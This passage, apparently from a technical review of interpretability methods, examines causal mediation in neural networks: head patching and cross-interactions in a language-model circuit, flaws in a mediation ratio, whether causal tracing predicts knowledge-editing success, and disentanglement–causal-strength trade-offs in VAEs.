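Neither ranking alone recovers the published circuit. The 26 highest-ranked heads include 14 of the circuit's 26 heads when ranked by pure effect and 19 when ranked by total effect. Together, the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's heads and at least 12 heads from outside it. The three missing heads have clearly negative effects in both directions, so a ranking by absolute size would pick them up. Using both directions therefore reduces the risk of missing a component but leaves more candidates to test.

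#### What hides the name movers?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether backup heads take over as soon as a name mover fails, as negative interaction might suggest. They ablated all three name movers by returning them to their baseline activations, then measured the total indirect effects of other heads again. The effects of three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers changed by less than 0.02. The effect of another backup head, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of L11H2 rose from −0.36 to 0.24.

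The negative name mover L10H7 changed more than any of these. Its effect rose by 1.52, from −1.25 to 0.27, when the name movers were absent. Ablating one group changes the other's effect by the same amount whichever group the researcher ablates first, so the joint effect of the name movers must also be 1.52 larger when L10H7 is absent. Much of what looks like backup is therefore a negative head that stops lowering the correct name's score once the name movers no longer supply that name.

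A single head's interaction score could not have revealed this, because it shows only that the head's effect depends on its bypass, which includes all the other heads.

#### Closer prompts can hide components

Making the two prompts in a pair more similar reduces the interaction, but it can also hide components by removing the contrast needed to detect them. In the name-identification task, swapping the two names instead of using unrelated ones makes the rankings agree almost perfectly. But both prompts then contain a repeated name, so the activity that detects repetition barely differs between them. As a result, all four induction heads drop out of the 26 highest-ranked, including L5H5, which ranked second with unrelated names.

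This supports the more general argument in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) that mediated interaction can carry important information, even though researchers often treat it as a nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow this argument and recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it.

### Patching several components together

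Two components also interact with each other. If a researcher ablates A and B together, the loss is:

joint loss = loss from A + loss from B + cross-interaction

Removing L8H6 alone causes a loss of 1.214, and removing L5H5 alone causes a loss of 1.082. Removing both causes a loss of 1.793, which is less than the sum of 2.296, so the cross-interaction is −0.503. L8H6 depends on information from L5H5, so it contributes less when L5H5 is absent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative cross-interactions for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a head that helps detect repetition.

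A positive cross-interaction means that each component matters more when the other is absent, as with partial substitutes. In the year-comparison task, removing one feedforward layer lowered the score by 0.374, and removing another lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

With more components, every subset of two or more has its own cross-interaction. The 26 heads of the circuit have about 67 million such subsets, so measuring each term is impractical. Measuring their sum takes only one additional run, with all the heads ablated. The separate losses of the 26 heads add up to 5.66, and ablating them all together gives a loss of 4.75, so the cross-interactions sum to −0.91. Large positive and negative terms can cancel in this sum, so a small value does not rule out strong interactions.

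The same calculation with two groups of heads gives a surprising result:

| Heads ablated | Loss in score difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every head does less damage than removing only the circuit, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. Removing the other heads lowers the score difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but improves it by about 1.08 when the circuit is absent, because those heads then push the model towards the wrong name.

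A common test of a circuit, known as faithfulness, removes everything outside the circuit and measures how much performance changes. Here the change is 1.44, but this measures the effect of the outside heads only while the circuit is working. To learn what those heads do without the circuit, researchers have to ablate the circuit first and then test the heads again.

### Testing the mediation ratio

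Roy and colleagues summarise level 4 in a single number, the mediation ratio. For a group of input features and an encoder layer, it is:

mediation ratio = (TE − RE) / TE

TE is the distance the latent code moves when the feature group changes. RE is the distance it still moves when the layer is held at its baseline activations. If the output is a single number and the effects don't change sign, RE is the pure direct effect, so the ratio is the total indirect effect divided by the total effect. The ratio is 3/4 for z1 and 2/4 for z2.

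Their earlier image study used a different numerator. By its written definition, the 2025 framework copies the component's changed activations into the baseline run, which measures the pure indirect effect. This gives 2/4 for z1 and 1/4 for z2. The two studies' mediation scores would therefore differ even for the same network and inputs.

Roy and colleagues clip the ratio to the range from 0 to 1. They call the fraction of ratios that fell outside this range before clipping the Nonlinear Interaction Strength. They argue that the ratio of a perfectly linear model always stays within the range, so values outside it indicate interactions. The simple examples in the table contradict both claims. In each row, both variables switch from 0 to 1 and the researcher holds one of them at 0.

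| Output | Variable held at 0 | Total effect | Remaining effect | Ratio with signs | Ratio from distances | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | z1 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Example network | z2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| y = 3·z1 − 2·z2 | z1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| y = 3·z1 − 2·z2 | z2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| y = 2·z1 − z2 | z1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the example network, both ratios are within the range, even though interaction accounts for a quarter of the total effect. The function y = 3·z1 − 2·z2 is linear, so it has no interaction, but its ratios fall outside the range because the two variables have opposing effects. The count therefore detects some cases of opposing effects, not nonlinearity.

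Distances create further problems because they have no sign. In the last row, z1 contributes 2 to a total effect of 1. Holding z1 at 0 changes the effect from 1 to −1, which is the same distance from the baseline, so the ratio is 0, as if z1 contributed nothing. In the rows for y = 3·z1 − 2·z2, clipping sets both ratios to 0, although the two variables together carry the entire effect.

When the ratio is computed from distances, RE cannot be negative, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 except through rounding. It can fall below the lower limit of the range only if removing the component increases the distance.

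Even without opposing effects or interaction, ratios based on distances may not sum to 1. Suppose the input change moves a two-dimensional code by (3, 4), a distance of 5. Component A supplies the 3 and component B supplies the 4. Holding A at its baseline leaves a distance of 4, which gives a ratio of (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. Holding B at its baseline leaves a distance of 3, which gives (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. The ratios sum to 0.6, although A and B account for the whole movement.

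A researcher can avoid this by measuring how far the lost movement points in the direction of the total movement. With T for the total movement and L for the movement lost when the component keeps its baseline value, both as vectors, the share is:

share = (L · T) / (T · T)

This gives shares of 9/25 = 0.36 for A and 16/25 = 0.64 for B, which add up to 1. A component that opposes the total movement gets a negative share.

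The mediation ratio uses the baseline, changed and noising runs. Measuring the interaction directly requires those three runs and the denoising run. For a vector output such as the latent code, the interaction is also a vector, and we can measure its size by its length relative to the total movement.

In the tabular study's sequential encoders, this test would give exactly zero for every whole layer, because no path bypasses the layer.

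## How do results from different levels combine?

The effect that passes through a latent variable is the variable's response to the input (level 1) multiplied by its effect on the output (level 2). Adding these products for all latent variables gives the total effect. This works only if the latent variables carry all of the input's effect on the output and the change in the input is small.

### The chain rule

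For small changes, the calculation is the chain rule of calculus:

dy/da = Σ (dz_d/da)·(∂y/∂z_d)

Here dz_d/da is the response of latent variable d to the input, and ∂y/∂z_d is the output's sensitivity to that variable while the others stay fixed. Suppose the factor a in the example network can take any value from 0 to 1. At a = 0, the terms are:

| Latent variable | Response to a | Sensitivity of y | Product |
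|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| z4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 3 |

Since z1 and z2 both equal a, the output formula simplifies to y = 3a + a², which has a slope of 3 at a = 0. The multiplication removes z3 and z4, each of which gives a misleading result at one of the two levels when that level is used alone.

The decoder of a standard VAE receives only the code, so the input can affect the output only through the code, and the formula holds for every number in the output. But the scores that Roy and colleagues report cannot be used directly in the formula, because the response matrix and CES both average absolute values, which discards the signs. For example, if y = z1 − z2 and both variables copy a, y never changes, yet the products of the absolute values add up to 2. CES also grows with the width of the sweep, so a researcher would have to divide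 it by the average shift, 1.5·s for the calibrated range, to get an approximate sensitivity.

Statisticians know the same calculation as the product-of-coefficients method. They fit one regression of the mediator M on the treatment T, and another of the outcome Y on both:

M = α·T + noise, Y = γ·T + β·M + noise

The indirect effect is α·β, the direct effect is γ, and the total effect is their sum. Baron and Kenny popularised this approach in psychology in 1986. According to *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013), it requires linearity and the assumption that mediator values are as good as random among people with the same treatment and prior characteristics. A researcher who sets the mediator in a network does not need the second assumption, but the network still has to be close to linear over the range of the experiment.

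### A route around the latent variables

Suppose a network has one latent variable, z = a, and a skip connection that takes the input directly to the output:

y = 2·z + 3·a

The response of z to the input a is 1 and the sensitivity of y to z is 2, so the effect through z is their product, 2. The total effect is 5, and the remaining 3 is the direct effect, which bypasses z. A direct effect can also cancel the effect through z completely. With y = 2·z − 2·a, the product is still 2, but changing a doesn't change y.

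The sum can also be too large because an effect that passes through two components in turn counts twice, as with the layers f0 and f1 in the path patching example. So the variables in the sum must together block every route, and none may feed another. The coordinates of a VAE's code meet both requirements, but a language model's attention heads meet neither, because the residual stream bypasses them and earlier heads feed later ones.

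### Large changes

When a changes from 0 to 1 in the example network, the total effect is 4, but the pure indirect effects of z1 and z2 add up to 3 and their total indirect effects add up to 5. The first sum is too low because denoising one variable at a time leaves out the product z1·z2, and the second is too high because noising one variable at a time counts the product twice.

Both errors shrink as the change gets smaller:

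| Change in a, from 0 | Sum of pure indirect effects | True total effect | Sum of total indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Repeating the measurement with a smaller change helps show why a sum does not match the measured total. The pure effects account for 75% of the total at a change of 1 and 97% at a change of 0.1, so curvature causes the mismatch. In the network with the skip connection, the product accounts for 40% of the total however small the change is. A mismatch that remains at small changes suggests a bypass or double counting.

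Averaging the two sums gives 4, which is correct here only because the output formula contains no product of more than two variables. If y = u·v·w and all three variables change from 0 to 1, each pure effect is 0 and each total indirect effect is 1. The sums are then 0 and 3, and their average is 1.5, but the true effect is 1.

The later versions of attribution patching use a more general solution. They average the sensitivity to each variable as all the variables move gradually from their baseline values to their changed values. For u, the sensitivity at a fraction t of the way is t², which averages 1/3. The three variables then contribute 1/3 each, and the sum is exactly 1. In the example network, the same procedure gives 2.5 for z1 and 1.5 for z2.

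The sum is exact for any smooth output, but each variable's share depends on the route. If z1 moves completely before z2 starts, each contributes 2. If z2 moves first, z2 contributes 1 and z1 contributes 3. The network determines the total of 4, but the split depends partly on a convention that the researcher has to state.

### Averages from different inputs

Even in a network with no bypass and no curvature within any single input, multiplying averages can go wrong. Suppose a latent variable responds to the factor only on half of the inputs, and the output depends on the variable only on the other half:

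| | First half of the inputs | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of the latent variable | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect on the output when set | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mediated effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product of the two averages is 0.25, but no input has a mediated effect. If the response and the effect instead occurred on the same half, both averages would still be 0.5 and the average mediated effect would be 0.5. In general:

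average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance is −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second. Neither level 1 nor level 2 can measure it, because it describes how the response and the effect vary together across inputs.

Social scientists ran into this problem when they tried to study a mechanism with two separate experiments, one that randomises the treatment and measures the mediator, and another that randomises the mediator and measures the outcome. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, constructed a population in which this design gets even the sign wrong:

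| Share of people | Effect of treatment on mediator | Effect of mediator on outcome | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 60% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Both experiments would find a positive effect, and multiplying the two effects would suggest a small positive mediated effect of 0.04. The true average is −0.2, because treatment raises the mediator in the same people whom a higher mediator harms. Glynn (2012), in *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects*, warns that multiplying can reverse the sign in this way or falsely show no effect, even when the estimate of each step is unbiased. One of his remedies is to stratify, or do the calculation within groups of similar people. *On Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Heterogeneous Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly multiplies the two effects for people with the same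 measured characteristics.

Researchers can stratify a network's inputs as finely as possible by treating each input as its own group. For each input, they multiply the response by the sensitivity, keeping the signs, and then average the products. Multiplying before averaging matters because the effect of setting a variable can vary greatly with context, as Duan's steering experiments on larger language models showed.

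Patching avoids the multiplication. It gives the mediator the value that the input change produces, instead of a fixed value from a sweep, and Imai and colleagues stress the same distinction in studies of people. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto also describe a crossover design in which each participant takes part twice. The second time, the researcher reverses the treatment but holds the mediator at its value from the first. This is the same procedure as a denoising or noising run. With people, it works only if the manipulation affects the outcome solely through the mediator. A researcher who overwrites a number in a network can assume that this condition holds.

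### When the levels disagree

Experiments at two levels can give conflicting results without either being wrong. The table lists possible causes for each kind of conflict and an experiment that can distinguish them.

| Result | Possible cause | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The variable responds to the input but has no effect when set | Nothing downstream uses it | Patch it in both directions and measure other outputs too |
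| | Another variable carries the same information | Set both variables together |
| | The sweep misses the values that matter | Set it to its value from the changed input |
| The variable has an effect when set but never responds | The input pairs do not vary the factor it encodes | Change other factors |
| | It is constant on natural inputs | Record its range over the dataset and sweep only within that range |
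| The variable passes both tests but shows no mediated effect | It responds on some inputs and affects the output on others | Multiply or patch input by input |
| | Its response is too small to reach the values at which the output changes | Sweep only between its baseline and changed values |
| | Another variable can replace it, or must change with it | Patch in both directions, then patch both variables together |
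| | Its effect is positive on some inputs and negative on others | Look at the individual effects before averaging |

Redundancy can make a variable look as unused as z4. When y = max(z1, z2) and both variables are 1, lowering only z1 leaves y at 1, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network ignores z1. Joshi and colleagues describe a related conflict in language models, where a probe can read a concept from a direction with high accuracy, but steering along that direction does not reliably change behaviour.

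An experiment on a variable that never responds to the input, like z3, can even reveal a strong interaction between the two. Suppose y = a·m, and m is 0 on every natural input. Setting m to 1 makes the output depend on a, but none of the input's effect passes through m because m never changes naturally. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto note that, in general, an interaction between treatment and mediator does not imply that any effect passes through the mediator.

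A variable can pass the tests at levels 1 and 2 without mediating the effect of an input change, if the change moves it only within a range where it doesn't affect the output. Suppose the output stays at 0 until z passes 2 and then rises with z. A change in the input moves z from 0 to 1, so z passes level 1, and a sweep of z up to 3 moves the output, so it also passes level 2. But patching in the natural value of 1 leaves the output at 0, because the effect in the sweep comes only from values above 2, which this input change doesn't reach.

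### Does agreement count as independent evidence?

When experiments at several levels identify the same component, their agreement adds less support if they could all be wrong for the same reason. They usually share a model, a set of inputs and an output measure, so a flaw in any of these can distort all the results.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two tests wrongly identifies a component 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. But if a shared flaw, such as prompts that change two factors at once, misleads both tests in 8% of cases, both are wrong slightly more than 8% of the time, so the second test adds little.

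In some experiments, results from different levels are guaranteed to agree. In a sequential network, patching a whole layer at level 3 transfers the entire effect, and the mediation ratio at level 4 is 1, both for the same algebraic reason. Agreement can also have a common cause in training. Roy and colleagues found a correlation of −0.886 between CES and reconstruction error across their 75 models. A second score that also falls when a network reconstructs its inputs poorly will agree with CES about which networks have strong circuits, even if the two scores have nothing else in common.

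#### Heads chosen and tested with the same data

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how results can appear to support a claim because they share a source of data. Wang and Veitch repeated an earlier experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. The earlier method selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true from false answers to a set of questions, then steers each head by adding the difference between its average activations for true and false answers.

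Steering worked much better on the selected heads than on 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the steering directions. If a head poorly distinguishes true from false answers, its estimated direction is noisy, so steering it may fail even if the head could control the behaviour.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible intervention for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The selected heads then performed about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and in many cases the random heads did too. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched fine-tuning, although none of the five had high probing accuracy. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to score given answers. Most of the original contrast therefore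 came from the choice of intervention, so it was weak evidence that the selected heads are where the model represents truthfulness.

#### Agreement between methods that differ

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods differ in important ways. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared three ways of finding the layers that recall a fact in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of generating text from left to right.

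- **Causal tracing** adds noise to the subject of the sentence, restores the original activations in a group of layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns.
- **Knockout** sets the outputs of a group of feedforward layers to zero in an ordinary run.
- **Gradient attribution** multiplies each activation by the slope of the answer's log-probability.

The layer rankings correlated with those from tracing at 0.90 to 0.98, so the result is unlikely to come from the added noise, which only tracing uses, or from the zeros, which only knockout uses. But all three methods drew on the same pool of facts and measured the probability of the correct answer. The comparison also used groups of ten layers, with neighbouring groups sharing nine, which smooths the curves and makes high correlations easier to get.

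Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence*, a guide to interpretability methods, argues that two causal tests support each other less than a causal test and an analysis of the weights do. Both causal tests assume that an intervention at one site isolates that component's contribution. In the example network, the output formula shows that z4 has no influence, and this evidence doesn't depend on any choice of inputs or replacement values.

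The guide also points out that interventions cannot distinguish a component that computes a signal from one that only passes it on. A component that copies a signal from an earlier layer responds to the input, changes the output when its value is set, and shows a mediated effect. All four levels can therefore give positive results for such a component, although the computation happened elsewhere.

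Researchers need to measure every level on the same inputs to multiply or compare effects correctly, but they need new inputs to get independent support. They can meet both needs by running all the levels on one set of inputs and then repeating the procedure on a second set, preferably with different wording and another output measure.

### Localisation and editing

Editing a model's weights is a different operation, so it provides a further test of localisation. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where language models recall facts. The largest average effects were in early and middle feedforward layers, at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one such layer so that the model gives a new answer. ROME worked well, and many researchers took this as support for the localisation.

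Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection fact by fact. They took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completes correctly, edited each one at nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer. They measured success by the rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

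| Used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, the strongest tracing effect was well outside the layers researchers usually edit, but edits in those layers still worked.

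Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain among the others. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The layer alone then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was most clearly positive when the edit had to produce the correct answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, but even there tracing added only about 3 points.

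They concluded that tracing and editing are suited to different questions, and the example network supports this. Tracing is a form of denoising, so it would find z1 and z2, which carry the effect of a. Someone editing the network to raise the output as much as possible would choose z3, which has the largest coefficient but carries none of that effect. A successful edit shows that changing a site can control the output, as a level 2 experiment does, but it doesn't show that the network normally uses that site.

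#### Later results

Later studies are more mixed. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with higher tracing effects. Park and Jo found that tracing and editing success followed almost the same pattern across layers in LLaDA, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already declined. The three localisation methods still agreed with one another on Dream, so adding more methods of the same kind would not have revealed this mismatch between tracing and editing.

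These comparisons average over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing can therefore find a useful region for a model as a whole without finding the best layer for a particular fact. The layer it finds for a single fact may also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20 across different wordings. This is only one fact, but if such shifts are common, they would weaken any fact-by-fact correlation between tracing results and editing success.

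In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer in three models. They found that one fixed layer per model usually worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. The table shows the share of rewrites that succeeded in GPT-2 XL on two datasets.

| How the layer was chosen | WikiBio | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 1.000 |
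| Best fixed layer | 0.826 | 0.987 |
| Gradient-based estimate | 0.748 | 0.959 |
| Causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.942 |

The top two rows are upper limits, because Datta and colleagues chose those layers using the test results. Their gradient-based estimate used a separate sample of facts, so it is the fairer comparison with tracing. It does clearly better than tracing on WikiBio and slightly better on CounterFact. Tracing also did better than choosing layers at random, so it provides some information about where to edit.

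*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found an even smaller difference in Gemma3, a model that processes both images and text. Edits scored 95.2 for reliability at layers chosen by tracing, 94.8 at the last three layers, and 96.0 when a program chose the layers for each input. When edits work at almost any reasonable layer, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores a fact.

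Researchers still use tracing for this purpose. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose six neighbouring layers in each of six model configurations. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to choose different layers for editing different forms of the same rule. In GPT-J, for example, the effects for formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2–4, while the effects for specific instances peaked in layers 13–15. Good editing results show that the chosen layers are suitable for editing, but only a comparison with other layers can show that tracing improved the choice.

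Park and Jo made that comparison directly. They edited 500 held-out facts in every group of four neighbouring layers and chose the group with the best results. Datta and colleagues found that a gradient-based estimate is 30 to 60 times faster than such a search. Tracing sometimes took about as long as the full search.

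## What have four-level studies found?

Two studies, the image study of 2025 and the tabular study of 2026, have applied all four levels to trained networks. Both compared several kinds of VAE, each with ten latent variables, and trained each architecture on each dataset from three random seeds.

| | Image study | Tabular study |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | Standard VAE, β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TC-VAE, DIP-VAE-II, VQ-VAE | The same without VQ-VAE |
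| Datasets | dSprites, 3DShapes, MPI3D, CelebA, SmallNORB | Adult Income, Credit Default, Bank Marketing, Wine Quality, dSprites |
| Encoder | Convolutional | Fully connected |
| Trained networks | 90 | 75 |

The β-VAE used β = 4 in both studies. FactorVAE and β-TC-VAE put extra weight on a narrower penalty that applies only to statistical dependence between latent variables. MPI3D contains images of a robot arm holding objects, and SmallNORB contains photographs of toys.

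### How DCI scores disentanglement

The main result of the image study relates CES to an established score called DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe how to compute the disentanglement part:

1. Train a model to predict each known factor from the latent code.
2. Record how important each latent variable is for predicting each factor, scaled so that the importances for a factor add up to 1.
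3. For each latent variable, work out what share p of its importance goes to each of the K factors, and compute D = 1 − H / ln K, where H = −Σ p·ln p.
4. Average D over the latent variables, weighted by their total importance.

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the predictors are gradient-boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) fitted to 10,000 examples. The following importances are invented:

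| Latent variable | Size | Position | D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |

The score is 0.8. Completeness measures the reverse, whether a single latent variable captures each factor, and informativeness measures how accurately the code predicts the factors. A code can score 0 on disentanglement and still be perfectly informative. For example, if one latent variable is size plus position and another is size minus position, each variable matters equally for both factors, but simple arithmetic recovers each factor exactly.

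D has the same formula as focus at level 1, but it uses importance for prediction instead of response to a change. The two scores can disagree about individual latent variables. Suppose A equals size and B equals size plus position. A responds only to size, and B to both factors. But a linear model has to predict position as B − A, so it uses A for both factors and B only for position. DCI therefore rates B as focused and A as mixed, the opposite of the level 1 result.

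Roy and colleagues claim that their feature-group score, FGD, equals DCI completeness when every group contains one independent feature. But by Eastwood and colleagues' definitions, the formula matches disentanglement instead, and the example shows that disentanglement and completeness can differ.

*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* reports a similar mismatch in a trained β-VAE with 24 latent variables. DCI linked latent variable 4 to the scale of an object, but interventions showed that variable 20 mainly controls scale. Changing variable 20 also affects variable 4, so variable 4 correlates with scale.

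### Does disentanglement cost causal strength?

The image study compared the β-VAE with the standard VAE on each dataset. It also correlated CES with DCI across the continuous architectures, which exclude the VQ-VAE.

| Dataset | Factors | Change in CES with β-VAE | Change in DCI with β-VAE | CES–DCI correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | −3.2 | +0.205 | −0.95 |
| 3DShapes | 6 | −4.0 | +0.136 | −0.98 |
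| MPI3D | 7 | −2.1 | −0.151 | none reported |
| CelebA | 10 | −1.0 | −0.012 | 0.18 |
| SmallNORB | 5 | −1.0 | −0.045 | 0.49 |

Only the correlations on dSprites and 3DShapes are statistically significant. The researchers nevertheless conclude that improving disentanglement reduced CES on all five datasets. The table shows that the β-VAE lowered CES on all five but raised the disentanglement score, DCI, on only two.

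Pooling the datasets reverses the sign, giving a correlation of 0.53. CES sums squared changes over all pixels, so colourful images produce higher values than small white shapes on black. The colourful 3DShapes images also happen to have factors that are easy to separate, so the pooled correlation has little to do with disentanglement.

#### A missing architecture

The correlation on 3DShapes seems to leave out one of the five architectures. The published p-value of 0.023 matches a correlation of −0.977 with four points, whereas five points would give 0.004. The p-value of the pooled correlation also fits 19 points better than the expected 20.

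The missing network is probably the DIP-VAE-II. Its DCI on 3DShapes is 0.867 and its CES is 19.5, both higher than the β-VAE's 0.805 and 18.8, so it doesn't fit the trade-off well. If it is included, the correlation between the published averages can be no stronger than about −0.92, whatever the β-TC-VAE's CES is, though that would still be strong.

#### Three seeds are few

On dSprites, the β-VAE's DCI ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across three runs with different seeds. The image study gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.176 to 0.434 for the average, but this is actually the average plus or minus one standard deviation. A t-interval, which accounts for the small number of runs, extends from about −0.1 to 0.7. All three β-VAE runs scored higher than all three standard runs, so the direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

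A sweep over β on dSprites, with one seed, gives more direct evidence:

| β | CES | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.471 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 0.573 |

CES falls at every step, while DCI rises overall but dips at β = 8. The researchers attribute the dip to a conflict between keeping and removing latent variables. The dip is smaller than the differences between seeds at β = 4, so it may be due to chance.

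*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* found the same overall rise in DCI on 3DShapes. Raising β from 1 to 8 increased DCI from 0.30 to 0.66 with 12 latent variables and from 0.49 to 0.73 with 24. A score based on interventions also rose, so the improvement does not come only from how DCI measures importance.

Not every disentanglement penalty produces this trade-off. When the image study varied the weight of FactorVAE's penalty from 10 to 80, DCI stayed between 0.130 and 0.138, and CES stayed between 7.65 and 7.68.

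#### What an average can hide

CES is averaged over all ten latent variables, so it falls when the penalty switches some of them off, even if the others keep their influence. Suppose five latent variables each carry one factor, five carry mixtures, and all ten have a CES of 8. Switching off the five mixtures halves the average CES to 4 and raises DCI to 1, although the other five variables still have a CES of 8.

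The trained networks partly fit this description. In one β-VAE on dSprites, CES ranged from 1.06 to 8.40 across the latent variables, compared with 4.60 to 10.49 in a standard VAE. The lowest CES was 77% lower than in the standard VAE, while the highest was only 20% lower. Most of the reduction in CES that comes with disentanglement occurs in variables that the network has largely stopped using.

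### Does the β-VAE run out of latent variables?

The image study attributes the β-VAE's mixed results to a shortage of capacity. A strong KL penalty switches off some latent variables, which does no harm when the model has more than it needs. But as the number of factors approaches the number of latent variables, too few remain active to represent each factor separately.

The SmallNORB results contradict this explanation. SmallNORB has five factors, as many as dSprites, so the β-VAE should have improved DCI there, but DCI got worse. The researchers mention the small amount of training data as another possible reason.

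The study's own counts of active latent variables don't fit a shortage either. It defines a variable as active if its CES is above 1:

| Dataset | Factors | Active variables in the β-VAE | DCI compared with the standard VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 10 | Higher |
| 3DShapes | 6 | 10 | Higher |
| MPI3D | 7 | 8 | Lower |
| CelebA | 10 | 10 | Lower |
| SmallNORB | 5 | 7 | Lower |

Every network has at least as many active variables as factors. For the explanation to hold on dSprites, the penalty would have had to remove three to five spare variables, but the count shows that it removed none.

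The threshold is questionable because a fixed CES value means something different for each dataset. The β-VAE's average CES was 18.8 on 3DShapes but 2.6 on MPI3D, so variables on MPI3D are much more likely to fall below 1. The decline on MPI3D is also hard to interpret because DCI was infinite for several networks on that dataset, and the researchers recommend using other scores there.

A direct test would change the number of latent variables while keeping the dataset and β fixed. The image study used ten latent variables throughout. Comparing the 3DShapes networks with 12 and 24 latent variables doesn't answer the question, because both have far more than the six factors require.

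### The collapse on tabular data

The β-VAE lost much more of its CES in the tabular study than it did on images. The table compares the β-VAE with the standard VAE. Reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between input and output.

| Dataset | CES, β-VAE | CES, standard | Error, β-VAE | Error, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.0003 | 0.078 | 0.951 | 0.477 |
| Credit Default | 0.087 | 0.160 | 0.523 | 0.246 |
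| Bank Marketing | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.791 | 0.297 |
| Wine Quality | 0.056 | 0.173 | 0.867 | 0.361 |
| dSprites | 0.133 | 0.168 | 0.260 | 0.246 |

On Adult Income, a set of census records, setting any latent variable had almost no effect on the output. The reconstruction error was the same for all three seeds to three decimal places, which suggests that every run ended in the same state. The simplest explanation is that the decoder produces the same record regardless of the code.

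The Wine Quality dataset shows how severe the other cases are. All 11 of its columns are continuous and scaled to a variance of 1, so a network that always outputs each column's average would have an error of about 1. The standard VAE's error is 64% lower than that, while the β-VAE's is only 13% lower.

The β-VAE had both a low CES and the smallest patching effects. The low CES alone could mean that the decoder ignores a code that still carries information. But the small patching effects mean that the encoder separates inputs less than the other models' encoders do, so the weakness is not confined to the decoder.

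Roy and colleagues advise against using the β-VAE on tables with mixed types of data. Their results support this advice for β = 4, the only value they tested. A smaller β might have avoided the collapse, so the results don't show that tables in general need a different architecture from images.

### Is reconstruction error a confounder?

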